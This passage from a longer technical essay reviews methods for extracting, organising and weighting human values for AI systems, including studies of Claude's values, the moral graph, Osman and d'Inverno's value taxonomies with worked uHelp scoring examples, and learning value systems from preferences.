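where *p* is the value's share of all mentions and *q* is the task's share. Suppose there are 100,000 mentions, of which 2% are of one value and 1% come from one task. The expected number for the combination is 20. If the researchers find 60, *r* is about 9.1, well above the threshold of 4.33 that they set to allow for the large number of comparisons. For historical accuracy and controversial events, *r* was 24.55. Since *r* grows with the size of the sample, a high figure shows that a link is very unlikely to be chance, but not that the value appears in most conversations about that task.

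Some labels in the hierarchy name a context, such as "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy", which appear as well as "personal autonomy". Schwartz's list doesn't make these distinctions. Unlike Axies, the method doesn't require anyone to define the contexts beforehand. However, it separates two meanings only if the model's labels express the difference. If the model labels messages from both uHelp communities "fairness", the method merges the duplicates and loses the difference between the two ideas of fairness.

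### How far to trust the labels

Six annotators checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They considered which values they would have named, then judged whether the model's answer covered these without reading too much into the text. They accepted the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases and the users' values in 93.8%. These figures are encouraging, but accepting a reasonable answer is much easier than arriving at the same one independently. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between annotators, which had been low for most values when crowd workers labelled opinions for Axies. The annotators also checked only the labels, not whether they had suitable parents in the hierarchy.

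Another worry is that Claude identified the values in its own conversations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it, but add that knowing the principles behind the answers could also make it more accurate. The human check would probably have caught values that Claude invented, but would be less likely to catch a habit of choosing "helpfulness" where "obedience" would describe the answer equally well. Having another company's model label the same texts would test for that habit better.

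A newer measurement has the same weakness. In Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), researchers grouped the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 broader values. Claude then marked which of these values were present in each of 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three recent models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from 20 languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling, so it also labelled its own conversations. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested for language bias on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out remaining bias.

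This study looked for values that occur in the same answers, much as Boyd and colleagues had done with words in essays, instead of grouping labels by meaning. It found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and depth. Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. The differences between models were small, with no model's average more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall mean. Together, the axes explain about 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values.

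The axes also suggest that a tree fits some values poorly, because each value in a tree must go under a single parent. Transparency is among the strongest values at both the rigour end of one axis and the candour end of another, and accommodation belongs to both deference and brevity.

Anthropic's tool for studying conversations also has Claude describe them, then groups the descriptions with k-means. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), warns that small differences in wording can split one topic across several groups, that a group can combine distinct behaviours, and that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. To measure how common something is, it recommends classifying texts into fixed categories, as the July study did with its 339 values.

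Differences between runs would be especially troublesome for agents that share a hierarchy. Suppose uHelp's assistants store a weight for how much each member cares about "mutual support", and the developers rerun the procedure a month later to include new messages. The new tree may split "mutual support" between "kindness" and "reliability", even if nobody's values have changed. The developers would then have to decide which new group should get each member's old weight.

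Anthropic warns in its guidance that if a prompt has no option for "nothing notable", Claude will find something in every text, however thin the evidence. Huang and colleagues allowed the answer "none", but Claude gave it for the assistant's values in only 1.4% of conversations.

### Values in other people's dilemmas

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o name the main value behind every option in a set of dilemmas. The dilemmas came from an existing collection of posts, each with two options and the benefits and drawbacks of both. In one post, the writer can move to a city or stay in a small town, and GPT-4o named the values as fulfilment and stability. Because the dilemmas are people's own, the method gets closer to what people care about, although the value labels are still a model's interpretation.

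Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels, taken from 100 posts in each of four forums. Both accepted 92% of them, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.83). As in the check on Claude's conversations, they reviewed existing labels instead of choosing their own.

The team then counted how often two values appeared on opposite sides of the same dilemma, using the level with 33 groups. The table shows the most frequent conflicts.

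| Forum | Dilemmas | Most frequent conflict | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskWomenAdvice | 3,095 | Security and respect | Security and connection |
| CareerAdvice | 1,760 | Stability and growth | Security and self-actualization |
| FriendshipAdvice | 484 | Security and connection | Security and respect |
| AskMenAdvice | 389 | Security and respect | Security and connection |

Conflicts were similar in the men's, women's and friendship forums but different in the career forum. The women's forum had the greatest variety of conflicts. It also had by far the most posts, which makes rare combinations more likely to appear, but Chen and colleagues still found a significant difference when they repeatedly resampled the data. These results support looking for values in one context at a time, since an assistant trained only on career questions would learn far more about growth than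 commitment.

Finally, the researchers gave the dilemmas to three models: GPT-4o (2024), DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (2025). Each model had to choose one option without explaining its choice. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

To compare the four top values, they calculated how often the model chose each one over the others. The winning rate *R*(*i*, *j*) is the share of dilemmas between values *i* and *j* in which the model chose the option with *i*. A value's score is the average of its three winning rates. If the model chooses growth over connection 60% of the time, over security 55% and over achievement 50%, growth scores 55%.

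Benevolence & Connection had the lowest score in all three models. Exploration & Growth scored higher than both Benevolence & Connection and Security & Stability, but its lead over Achievement & Impact was not significant. The results varied somewhat with context. All three models gave more weight to security and less to growth in the women's forum than in the career forum. Chen and colleagues worry that if many people take advice from such models, the models could push them all towards self-development and away from caring for others.

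Testing that worry would require a comparison with human advisers, which the study lacks. A score of 50% would mean that the models chose a value as often as its rivals, but good advice needn't be evenly balanced. Someone who asks strangers whether to stay loyal to a friend may already have good reasons not to. If experienced human advisers also chose growth over connection in most of these dilemmas, the models' choices would look less like a bias. Models also don't necessarily agree on other questions. Anthropic researchers gave models from several companies scenarios in which two values conflict. In the scenarios where the answers differed most, Claude models put "ethical responsibility" first more consistently than the others did. Because the researchers selected these scenarios for disagreement, this result doesn't contradict the shared pattern in the Reddit dilemmas.

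The study also assumes that a single main value motivates each option. People may choose the same option for different reasons, like the uHelp members who turn down strangers. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore how they would respond in concrete situations and which values came first for them there. They found that similar answers can follow from different priorities, and that people's general questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted their priorities in these situations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one value per option is a simplification. Their winning rates are best read as describing which kinds of option the models choose, because the models may have had other reasons for choosing them.

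### Close in meaning, or one above the other?

The hierarchy depends on embeddings, but closeness between embeddings is symmetric, like the overlap between values in the Axies study, so it can't show which of two labels is more specific. For example, the closeness between "accuracy" and "historical accuracy" doesn't show that historical accuracy is a kind of accuracy.

In the hierarchy of Claude's values, the 3,307 labels at the bottom include both "accuracy" and "historical accuracy", and both "clarity" and "architectural clarity". The procedure never places one of these labels under another, because a model writes a new name for the parent of each group. At best, the general value and the specific one become siblings. A label's height in the tree therefore reflects the round in which it was created, and may be a poor guide to how general the value is.

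Grouping values by similarity can also hide conflicts between them. In the women's forum, the fourth most frequent conflict was between security and stability. Judging by their names, both belong under Security & Stability, and an embedding would place the two words near each other, yet the people who wrote those posts had to choose between them. Because the winning rates compare only different top values, a dilemma between two options under the same top value doesn't affect the scores.

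Chen and colleagues tested their hierarchy by having two of their team each assign 458 of the 2,288 labels to one of the four top values by hand. The two agreed on 423 labels, with a kappa of 0.90, and the clustering had put 96.7% of those under the same top value. This is a good result for the broad division, especially after three rounds of grouping, but it doesn't test the levels in between. For example, "Perseverance in Love" lies under "Loyalty in Relationship", then "Commitment", then Benevolence & Connection. Assigning it to Benevolence & Connection doesn't show whether loyalty is a kind of commitment or the reverse. Neither team ran a stricter test, which would show people one link at a time, sometimes with the two values swapped, and ask whether the lower value is a kind of the upper one.

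*VALUEFLOW* tests embeddings more directly. It takes hierarchies from existing theories, including Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, and checks whether texts that share more of the same branch also have closer embeddings. It compares two existing embedding models, one of them designed for values, with a new one trained on the hierarchies. The new model learned to place texts close together when they share a branch and take the same side, so that a text defending a value does not land next to one rejecting it. It ordered pairs of texts correctly more often than the other two, by over 20%, and its similarity scores followed the hierarchy much more closely, so ordinary embeddings evidently miss much of the structure.

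Training such a model, however, requires an existing hierarchy. The model could help sort new texts into Schwartz's tree, but it would not discover the right tree for a new community. Because it learned from the same kind of labels that the test uses, its lead probably overstates how well it would handle values from outside those theories.

*VALUEFLOW* also uses language models to place each text in an existing hierarchy, as an alternative to clustering. Seven models vote on which top-level category fits the text. A category wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by at least two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option, and people decide any cases that remain unresolved. The models then vote on the branches of the winning category, and continue down the hierarchy until the text reaches the bottom or a majority votes "neutral".

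A text about a neighbour who brings soup to a sick friend might be labelled self-transcendence, then more specifically benevolence, then caring. If the models can't distinguish between caring and dependability in the text, the label stops at benevolence to avoid a guess. The links between general and specific values come from theorists, so they don't depend on distances between embeddings. But any fixed list can leave values out, and here a message about privacy would have to go under security or self-direction, or count as neutral.

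The same paper includes a suggestive test of whether the parts of a value add up to the whole. The researchers asked models to answer as someone who values caring and dependability, and compared the results with answers for benevolence, the value above both. The answers broadly matched. But they matched similarly when the researchers combined power and security to produce face, which lies between those two on Schwartz's circle and above neither. An agent therefore can't use this test to tell whether a value is the parent of two others or only their neighbour.

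### From short labels to values cards

Labels of one to four words are easy to count and sort, but they leave out what each value requires. Huang and colleagues add that short English labels may underrepresent other cultures, even though the conversations they studied were in many languages.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe values with "values cards" instead of labels such as "honesty". They define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, leaving out things that matter only as a means. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for a personal talk, but only the second concern reflects a value. A card has a title, a short summary and a list of such concerns. "Honesty" becomes at least three cards,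 one about matching claims to the evidence, one about avoiding misunderstandings, and one about saying what feels true to oneself.

For uHelp, one card for fairness might list "whether she has helped others as often as she has asked", and another might list "whether the same volunteer always gets the late calls". These are unlikely to be merged by mistake, and an assistant could use either list to judge a particular request. The cards are text, so a program would need a language model or a person to apply them.

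The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who refuses to do his homework, or the weapons used by the 6 January 2021 rioters. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what had mattered to them then. This worked for 97% of participants, and removing duplicates left 85 values.

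Klingefjord and colleagues asked people which of two values is wiser in a given context, rather than averaging or clustering these values. They argue that clustering would lose the knowledge of which value suits which context, and that averaging would produce only "the fat middle of wisdom". They count one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context, because it captures what really mattered about the other or balances it with further concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone moving from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" has 100 links.

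The researchers used PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages, to find the leading value in each context. A value scores highly if many links lead to it, especially from other high-scoring values. If some participants judge *A* wiser than *B* and others judge *D* wiser than *A*, the support that *A* gained over *B* also counts in favour of *D*. This can raise the rank of values held by people with relevant experience. For example, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion. It rose towards the top of the PageRank order as the researchers included more participants, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

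About 89% of participants said the process represented them well. When shown their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% also found its position fair. The median time was 15 minutes, far less than Axies requires of its annotators.

The stories are the weakest part of the study. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants saw only a favorable account of each change. The researchers acknowledge this and call for tests of how easily a convincing story sways people. They also note that the graph contains only one small cycle, in which people judge *A* wiser than *B*, *B* wiser than *C*, and *C* wiser than *A*. But if the model mostly proposed a single direction for each pair of values, cycles would be rare however divided people were. Showing half the participants each story in reverse would help to test this explanation.

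A link in the moral graph records which of two values should guide an answer in a context, according to most of the participants who judged the change. It doesn't record which value is more specific, so the graph cannot replace a tree. Recording the majority's judgment suits a chatbot that has to give one answer, but it suits a group of agents less well, because the finished links don't show that a minority thought the change made the person less wise. The outcome also depends on how finely the contexts divide the situations. GPT-4 derived the contexts from the chatbot questions, so two communities that asked for help in the same words would share a context, and the graph might rank one community's idea of fairness as wiser for both.

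## Value taxonomies whose lowest level a machine can check

Nardine Osman and Mark d'Inverno want values that ordinary software can check, unlike values cards. In the model they presented at a 2024 conference on multi-agent systems, a value branches into more specific values until the branches end in conditions that a program can test against its records, such as how often a member has asked for help. People decide which value is a more specific version of which, so the structure doesn't depend on distances between embeddings.

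Osman and d'Inverno use uHelp as their running example. The example's two ideas of fairness come from real discussions with uHelp communities, but its importance numbers are only illustrative.

### Labels above, properties below

A value taxonomy consists of a set of nodes *N*, a set of links *E* and an importance function *I*. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". The others are properties, which are conditions that a program can verify in any state of the system. Each link runs from a more general value to a more specific one. The importance function assigns a number to a node, or leaves it undefined if nobody has supplied one. Osman and d'Inverno (2023) at first required a number for every node in *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI*. They later dropped this requirement and acknowledge that people find it hard to rate everything.

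uHelp's taxonomy for fairness looks like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - *p*₁: a member's requests are in proportion to her offers of help
      - *p*₂: a member's requests are in proportion to the times she was chosen to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - *p*₃: the volunteers' shares of the work are nearly equal
    - Fair reward (no property yet)

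Balanced give and take has two properties because a value can have more than one grounding. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp started with only *p*₂. Some members kept offering help but nobody chose them, so the app stopped them from asking for help. The developers then added *p*₁, which gives credit for the offer itself.

The taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that every link has a general end and a specific end. "Acyclic" means that no chain of links leads back to its start, so no value can be more general than itself. Unlike in a tree, a node can have several parents. Equal treatment, for example, is a more specific form of both equality and social justice, which Schwartz counts under universalism. Having several parents would also suit a value like transparency, which belonged to two separate axes in Anthropic's study of Claude.

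In the model, a property cannot have anything below it. "Requests are in proportion to offers" is concrete, so an abstract idea such as give and take cannot be a more specific version of it. One property could in principle sit above another if every case that met the lower one also met the upper one. For example, a member who asks no more often than she gives also meets the looser condition of asking at most 125% as often. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, a longer account of the model, exclude such pairs for now. Allowing them would require software to check that each pair fits together, and it is unclear whether a property higher up should count for more when an agent evaluates behaviour.

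A label can be at the bottom of the taxonomy, as fair reward is, but only properties are used to calculate how well behaviour fits a value. Fair reward therefore has no effect on the result until someone writes a property for it, however important people say it is.

A machine could therefore do without the labels, but Osman and d'Inverno keep them for the people who have to discuss what a value means. When the volunteers for older people arrived, the labels showed them that the existing branch described reciprocity, so they could propose another branch beside it. With only a list of conditions, it would have been harder to see that both communities were arguing about fairness.

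### Coherent importance

The importance of a value ranges from −1 (opposed) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (of the utmost importance). This scale allows degrees of opposition, whereas Schwartz's questionnaire has a single step for it.

A taxonomy is coherent if the importance of every parent is a combination of the importances of its children. Osman and d'Inverno set three conditions for the combination:

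- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
- Idempotence: if all the children are equally important, the parent has the same importance.
- Monotonicity: making a child more important never makes the parent less important.

Idempotence and monotonicity keep the parent between its least and its most important child. Suppose three children have importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If all three were at 0.2, the parent would be at 0.2 as well. Raising two of them to 0.5 and 0.8 cannot lower the parent, so it must be at least 0.2. The same reasoning from the top shows that it is at most 0.8. With symmetry added, the combination has to be some kind of average, and Osman and d'Inverno use the ordinary mean:

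*I*(parent) = (sum of *I* over its children) / (number of children)

Schwartz also calculates the importance of a broad value as the mean of its items. But the median and the maximum meet all three conditions too. With the mean, dividing a value more finely can change its parent's calculated importance. If a value has two children at 0.8 and 0.2, its importance is 0.5. Replacing the less important child with two children at 0.2 each lowers the parent to 0.4, although nobody's priorities have changed. The maximum would stay at 0.8.

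Because people rarely rate every node, Osman and d'Inverno also provide a procedure that fills the gaps. It starts at the top and repeats until nothing changes:

- If a parent has a number and exactly one of its children lacks one, that child gets whatever number makes the mean correct. With fairness at 0.6 and reciprocity at 0.9, fair treatment gets 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3.
- If several children lack numbers and nothing below them has one, they share the remainder equally.
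- If a parent has no number but all its children do, it takes their mean. If only some of them do, and nothing below the others has a number, the parent and the remaining children all take the mean of the known ones.
- If a parent's number contradicts those of its children, the procedure reports an error and stops.

The published steps do not check that a result stays on the scale. For example, with fairness at 0.9 and reciprocity at 0.2, fair treatment would get 1.6. A developer should treat such a result as another sign that the ratings conflict.

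### The same nodes in another context

A context-based taxonomy has the same nodes and links as the general one, but its own importance function. If a new context needs a value or property that the general taxonomy lacks, someone adds it to the general taxonomy first. If a context doesn't need a node, that node's importance there is 0. Every community can therefore see the ideas that others have contributed and decide how much weight to give them.

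In the uHelp example, the general taxonomy at first contained only the single mothers' branch. The volunteers added "balanced division of labour" and gave no weight to "give and take". Osman and d'Inverno then imagine the mothers seeing the new property in the enlarged taxonomy, liking it and adopting it alongside their own.

| Community | *p*₁ (offers) | *p*₂ (times chosen) | *p*₃ (equal shares) |
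|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers for older people | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Single mothers, after the change | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |

This lets two communities notice when they use the same word to mean different things. Both say "fairness", but anyone can check the items below it in each taxonomy and see that the communities agree on *p*₃ and differ on *p*₁.

The volunteers' zeros are questionable, however. Zero stands for indifference, but Osman and d'Inverno report that balanced give and take was against this community's values, because older people should feel free to ask for help without giving any. A negative number would fit better. Suppose a rule perfectly enforces both balanced give and take and equal shares. An assistant with *p*₁ at 0 would not mark the rule down for stopping older people from asking for help, whereas setting *p*₁ to −0.5 would remove some of the credit the rule earns for equal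 shares.

Osman and d'Inverno add that the model can represent all five kinds of value change that van de Poel distinguishes. A new value becomes a new label, a new specification becomes a new property, and changes in relevance or priority become new importances. They also suggest that each context could have its own properties, so that software could recognise when a context applies by checking whether those properties are true. They do not develop this idea, and contexts can overlap. A single mother who also volunteers for older people belongs to both communities, and the model doesn't specify which importances her assistant should use when she asks a fellow volunteer for help.

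### Scoring behaviour

The alignment score expresses how well the behaviour of *e*, which may be a person, a program or a whole community, fits a taxonomy in its context *c*:

*A*(*e*, *V*) = (Σ *I*(*p*) × *sd*(*e*, *p*)) / *n*

The sum is over all *n* properties, where *I*(*p*) is the importance of property *p* in that context and *sd*(*e*, *p*) is the degree to which *e*'s behaviour satisfies it. This is the same kind of calculation as the weighted rule for Schwartz's values, except that the action scores come from conditions a program can check.

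Suppose the single mothers' community has norms that spread tasks almost equally, so that it satisfies *p*₃ to a degree of 0.9. Its incentives to volunteer work less well, and it satisfies *p*₁ to a degree of 0.5. For this example, Osman and d'Inverno set the importance of *p*₁ to 1 and that of *p*₃ to 0.5, and leave *p*₂ out:

*A* = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

Very different behaviour can produce the same score. A community that satisfied *p*₁ to 0.95 and *p*₃ to 0 would also score 0.475. An assistant that has to explain a low score or suggest an improvement should therefore keep the results for each property.

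The degrees of satisfaction come from records. For *p*₃, a program measures the difference Δ between the actual division of tasks and an equal one, and compares it with a threshold ε:

*sd* = 1 − Δ/ε if Δ is below ε, and −(Δ − ε) / (Δmax − ε) otherwise

Satisfaction is 1 when the shares are equal, 0 at the threshold, and −1 at the largest possible difference, Δmax. If three volunteers do eight, two and two of twelve tasks, the difference is 0.231 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures that Osman and d'Inverno suggest. The largest possible difference, when one person does everything, is 1.099. Satisfaction is then 0.23 with a threshold of 0.3, and −0.13 with a threshold of 0.1. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides whether this division counts as fair, and neither community said anything about thresholds.

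The scale of satisfaction is also inconsistent. Osman and d'Inverno assume a range from 0 to 1 when they introduce the score, but their formulas for uHelp give values from −1 to 1. The score stays between −1 and 1 in both cases. On the narrower scale, it can be negative only if a property that people oppose is satisfied, while on the wider scale, failing a property that they care about can also make it negative.

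### Errors in the uHelp example

The mothers wanted to stop members from constantly asking for help and never offering any. Yet the formal definition of *p*₁ is

requests / offers > 1

A member meets this condition by asking more often than she offers. The formula for its degree of satisfaction points the same way. If *R* is the ratio of requests to offers and *R*max is a ceiling chosen by the designers, then

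*sd* = (*R* − 1) / (*R*max − 1) if *R* is above 1, and *R* − 1 otherwise

With a ceiling of 5, a member who asked ten times and offered five times gets 0.25, while one who asked five times and offered ten times gets −0.5. An assistant using this formula would reward the behaviour the mothers complained about. This is clearly a slip, because Osman and d'Inverno elsewhere use offering help more often than asking for it as an example of a property. But the same inequality appears in the first version of May 2023, the conference paper, the longer paper and the revision of February 2026.

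Inverting the fraction corrects the direction, but the result measures generosity more than balance, because a member who gives as much as she asks for would still get 0 and only one who gives five times as much would get 1. A limit on asking, such as 125% of the number of times a member has helped, would be closer to what the mothers meant, although a newcomer who has not yet helped anyone would exceed it with her first request.

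The example also scores a whole community, although the property concerns one member's requests and offers. If a program added up everyone's requests and offers, a member who only asks and one who only offers would cancel out, and the community would look balanced. The share of members who meet the condition might be a better measure.

Dividing by the number of properties causes a different problem. Even if the community in the example satisfied both properties completely, it would score only (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 0.75, because *p*₃ has an importance of only 0.5. The score also depends on whether *p*₂ is counted. By definition, a context-based taxonomy keeps all the nodes of the general one, including those with an importance of 0. Counting *p*₂ lowers the community's actual score from 0.475 to 0.317, although its behaviour and priorities are the same.

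Dividing by the sum of the importances would solve both problems. The example would score 0.95 / 1.5, or about 0.63, perfect behaviour would score 1, and a property with no importance would not affect the score. If some importances are negative, the divisor should be the sum of their absolute values. The original formula still ranks actions correctly for an agent that judges them all by one taxonomy, since it divides every total by the same number. But its scores are misleading as a measure of how well a community is doing or how it compares with another. With the importances in the table above, the highest possible score would be 0.9 for the volunteers if only *p*₃ counted, and 0.75 for the mothers with *p*₁ and *p*₃.

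Properties without importance also affect the labels above them. Osman and d'Inverno write that the upper nodes in the volunteers' taxonomy inherit the 0.9 of *p*₃. That is true if the program removes the branches with zero importance before it calculates the means. In the longer paper, however, the program calculates the means first, then hides those branches to make the diagram easier to read. The table shows the results of both orders.

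| Value | Volunteers, branches removed first | Volunteers, means first | Mothers, branches removed first | Mothers, means first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | removed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fair treatment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairness | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

For the volunteers, the importance of fairness halves. For the mothers, the order of the steps determines whether reciprocity matters more than fair treatment, because the unused *p*₂ lowers the average of the value above it. The alignment score for fairness is unaffected, since it uses only the properties. But the upper levels would mislead a member who checks them to see which values her assistant attributes to her, and an agent that weighs fairness as a whole against privacy. Using the maximum instead of the mean would give the same result in either order, as long as no importance is negative.

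These errors are all easy to correct, and none undermines the idea of breaking a value down into something checkable. They came to light because the model is explicit enough to calculate with, whereas a reversed inequality could not have been found if the value had been given only as the word "reciprocity".

### Who writes the taxonomy

The people concerned choose the labels, and engineers write the properties. Labels can come from the bottom up, as fairness did in uHelp's design meetings, or from the top down, when an institution such as a fire brigade already has official values. The rest of the taxonomy then comes from discussions about what those values mean in practice.

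This division of work makes sense, since few single mothers would want to define a distance between distributions. But it leaves the most consequential decisions in the part the community is least likely to examine. Members could approve "balanced give and take" without seeing the inequality that defines it, and the thresholds and ceilings are just as hidden. One safeguard would be to apply each property to a few invented members and ask the community whether the results seem right. Anyone shown that a member who asked ten times and offered five did better than one who did the opposite would have noticed the mistake.

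Osman and d'Inverno describe gathering the links, importances and properties as the greatest practical difficulty of their model, which needs much more information than a list of labels. Some of the doctors they worked with were willing to discuss values, relations and priorities, but Osman and d'Inverno think that asking the same of uHelp's users may be too demanding. They propose extending methods like Axies to find the relations between values, which the Axies lists lack.

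They leave learning properties and importances to other methods, such as those in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also leave open how a group arrives at a single taxonomy.

### Scores for firefighters

In *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) worked with members of the Catalan Fire Brigade to specify two of its values by hand, without a taxonomy. Professionalism means following the brigade's rules, which put firefighters' safety ahead of risky tactics. Proximity means responding quickly to the needs of the local community, even at some risk.

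In their simulation, a trainee faces a fire in a block of flats. Each state combines the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the trainee knows the situation, and the trainee's health. There are 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 possible states. For each value, the team wrote a score from −1 to 1 for every action in every state. The table shows the scores at the start, when the fire is moderate, four people are inside, the equipment isn't ready and the trainee knows little about the situation.

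| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate a person | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare the equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Find out more about the situation | 1 | −0.5 |

An action's scores depend on the state. Preparing equipment that is already ready gets −1 for both values because it wastes time, and trying to evacuate an empty area gets the same scores. The scores are based on whether an action is appropriate in its situation, not on its outcome. Properties in a taxonomy can also apply to the action itself, for instance by forbidding lies regardless of their effects, but those for uHelp concern only results.

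The program adds up the scores for each value over a whole sequence of actions and keeps the two totals separate. It then looks for Pareto-optimal sequences, meaning that no other sequence does better on one value without doing worse on the other. It has to compare whole sequences because an action's immediate scores don't show how it affects later steps. At the start, containing the fire scores higher than preparing the equipment on both values, but a trainee with working equipment can do more later without getting hurt. Keeping the totals separate also reveals when a good result for one value comes with a bad one for the other, which a single score can hide. For example, a trainee might learn that entering at once served proximity but neglected professionalism.

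Osman and colleagues wrote the scores by hand because data on firefighters' decisions are scarce. They have run the simulation but not yet tried it in real training, so there is no evidence that it changes how anyone behaves in a fire.

Osman and colleagues cite the taxonomy model but attach the scores directly to the two labels instead of using a taxonomy. This is simpler, and may be enough for one brigade with two agreed values, but it hides part of what the values mean. They note that professionalism can also include staying calm, communicating well and continuing to learn, none of which affects the scores. In a taxonomy, these would be labels without properties, like fair reward in uHelp, and a training officer could see that a high score for professionalism covers only part of it. The officer could also compare brigades. Many fire services in Ecuador emphasise self-sacrifice, so their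 idea of professionalism might need different properties under the same label.

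## Learning what values mean and how much they weigh from preferences

Osman and colleagues wrote their firefighters' 4,000 scores by hand, two for each of five actions in 400 states. A program can instead estimate such scores from people's answers to questions such as which of two train trips is more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, do this for a whole group of people. They start from value labels that someone has already chosen, for instance with Axies. They then learn from people's preferences how well each option fits each value and how much each value matters to different people.

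### Scores and weights

A grounding function scores every option on each value. A person's value system is a set of positive weights, one per value, that add up to 1. As in the weighted rule for Schwartz's values, the program multiplies each score by the weight of its value and adds up the results. The table shows two invented trips.

| Trip | Comfort | Efficiency | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
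|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A traveller with the first set of weights takes trip A, and one with the second set takes trip B. They agree on how comfortable and how efficient each trip is, and differ only in how much they care about comfort and efficiency. The model assumes that all people share one grounding but have their own weights.

### Why people judge each value separately

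A traveller who chooses trip A may care most about comfort. Or she may care most about efficiency and regard A as the efficient trip because she can work on the way. Both explanations fit her choice, so a program given only that choice cannot determine which is right, and data on more of her choices would not necessarily be enough either.

The scale of the scores causes a similar problem. If the program measured comfort from 0 to 100, trip A would score 90 and trip B 40. Weights of about 0.02 for comfort and 0.98 for efficiency would produce the same choices as 0.7 and 0.3 did before. Anyone who saw only the new weights would think this traveller hardly cares about comfort. A related paper on single agents, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such weights depend on the units of the scores.

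Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use two kinds of comparisons between options. Comparisons on a single value, such as which of two trips is more comfortable or whether they are equally comfortable, train the grounding. Overall choices, such as which trip someone would take, train the weights.

Even answers about a single value reveal only how the trips rank on it, not their scores. Suppose that, of three more trips, P scores 1 for comfort and 0 for efficiency, Q scores 0 and 1, and everyone places R between them on both values. A traveller prefers P to Q, and Q to R. If R scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for efficiency explain her preferences, because the totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. But if R scores 0.3 for comfort and 0.7 for efficiency, its total lies between those of P and Q whatever the weights are, so R can never come last. Both sets of scores rank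 the trips correctly on each value, but only the first can explain her choices, so the program has to learn scores and weights together.

The paper on single agents avoids this problem by asking how much better one option is than another. With enough exact answers, linked by a chain of comparisons, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, so any given weights rank the options in the same order with either set of scores. People can rarely give exact answers, but the paper suggests they could rate each option on a simple scale and the program could convert the ratings. In simulations, the method recovered the scores for a road network almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons. It was less accurate for a firefighting task, even with 10,000 comparisons, because the scores there follow more complicated rules.

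### How well a few groups describe a society

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for a small number of groups, or clusters, whose members have similar weights. This is a middle option between learning separate weights for every person and learning one set for everyone. Three measures, each between 0 and 1, describe how good a solution is.

- Coherence is the share of people's answers about single values that the common grounding predicts correctly.
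- Representativeness is the share of people's overall choices that their group's weights predict correctly.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would choose differently.

The first two are averages over people, so someone who answered many questions counts no more than someone who answered few.

Conciseness measures the difference between groups, so it discourages unnecessary ones. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 lead to trip A, and so do weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If two groups with these weights also agreed on every other pair of trips, conciseness would be 0 and one group would be redundant.

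The aim is to find the most coherent grounding first and then, without giving up any coherence, to make this ratio as large as possible:

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

A high ratio means that the groups differ clearly from each other while each fits its own members well.

To train the scores, the program needs to know how close it came to a wrong prediction. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores *s* of two options into a probability:

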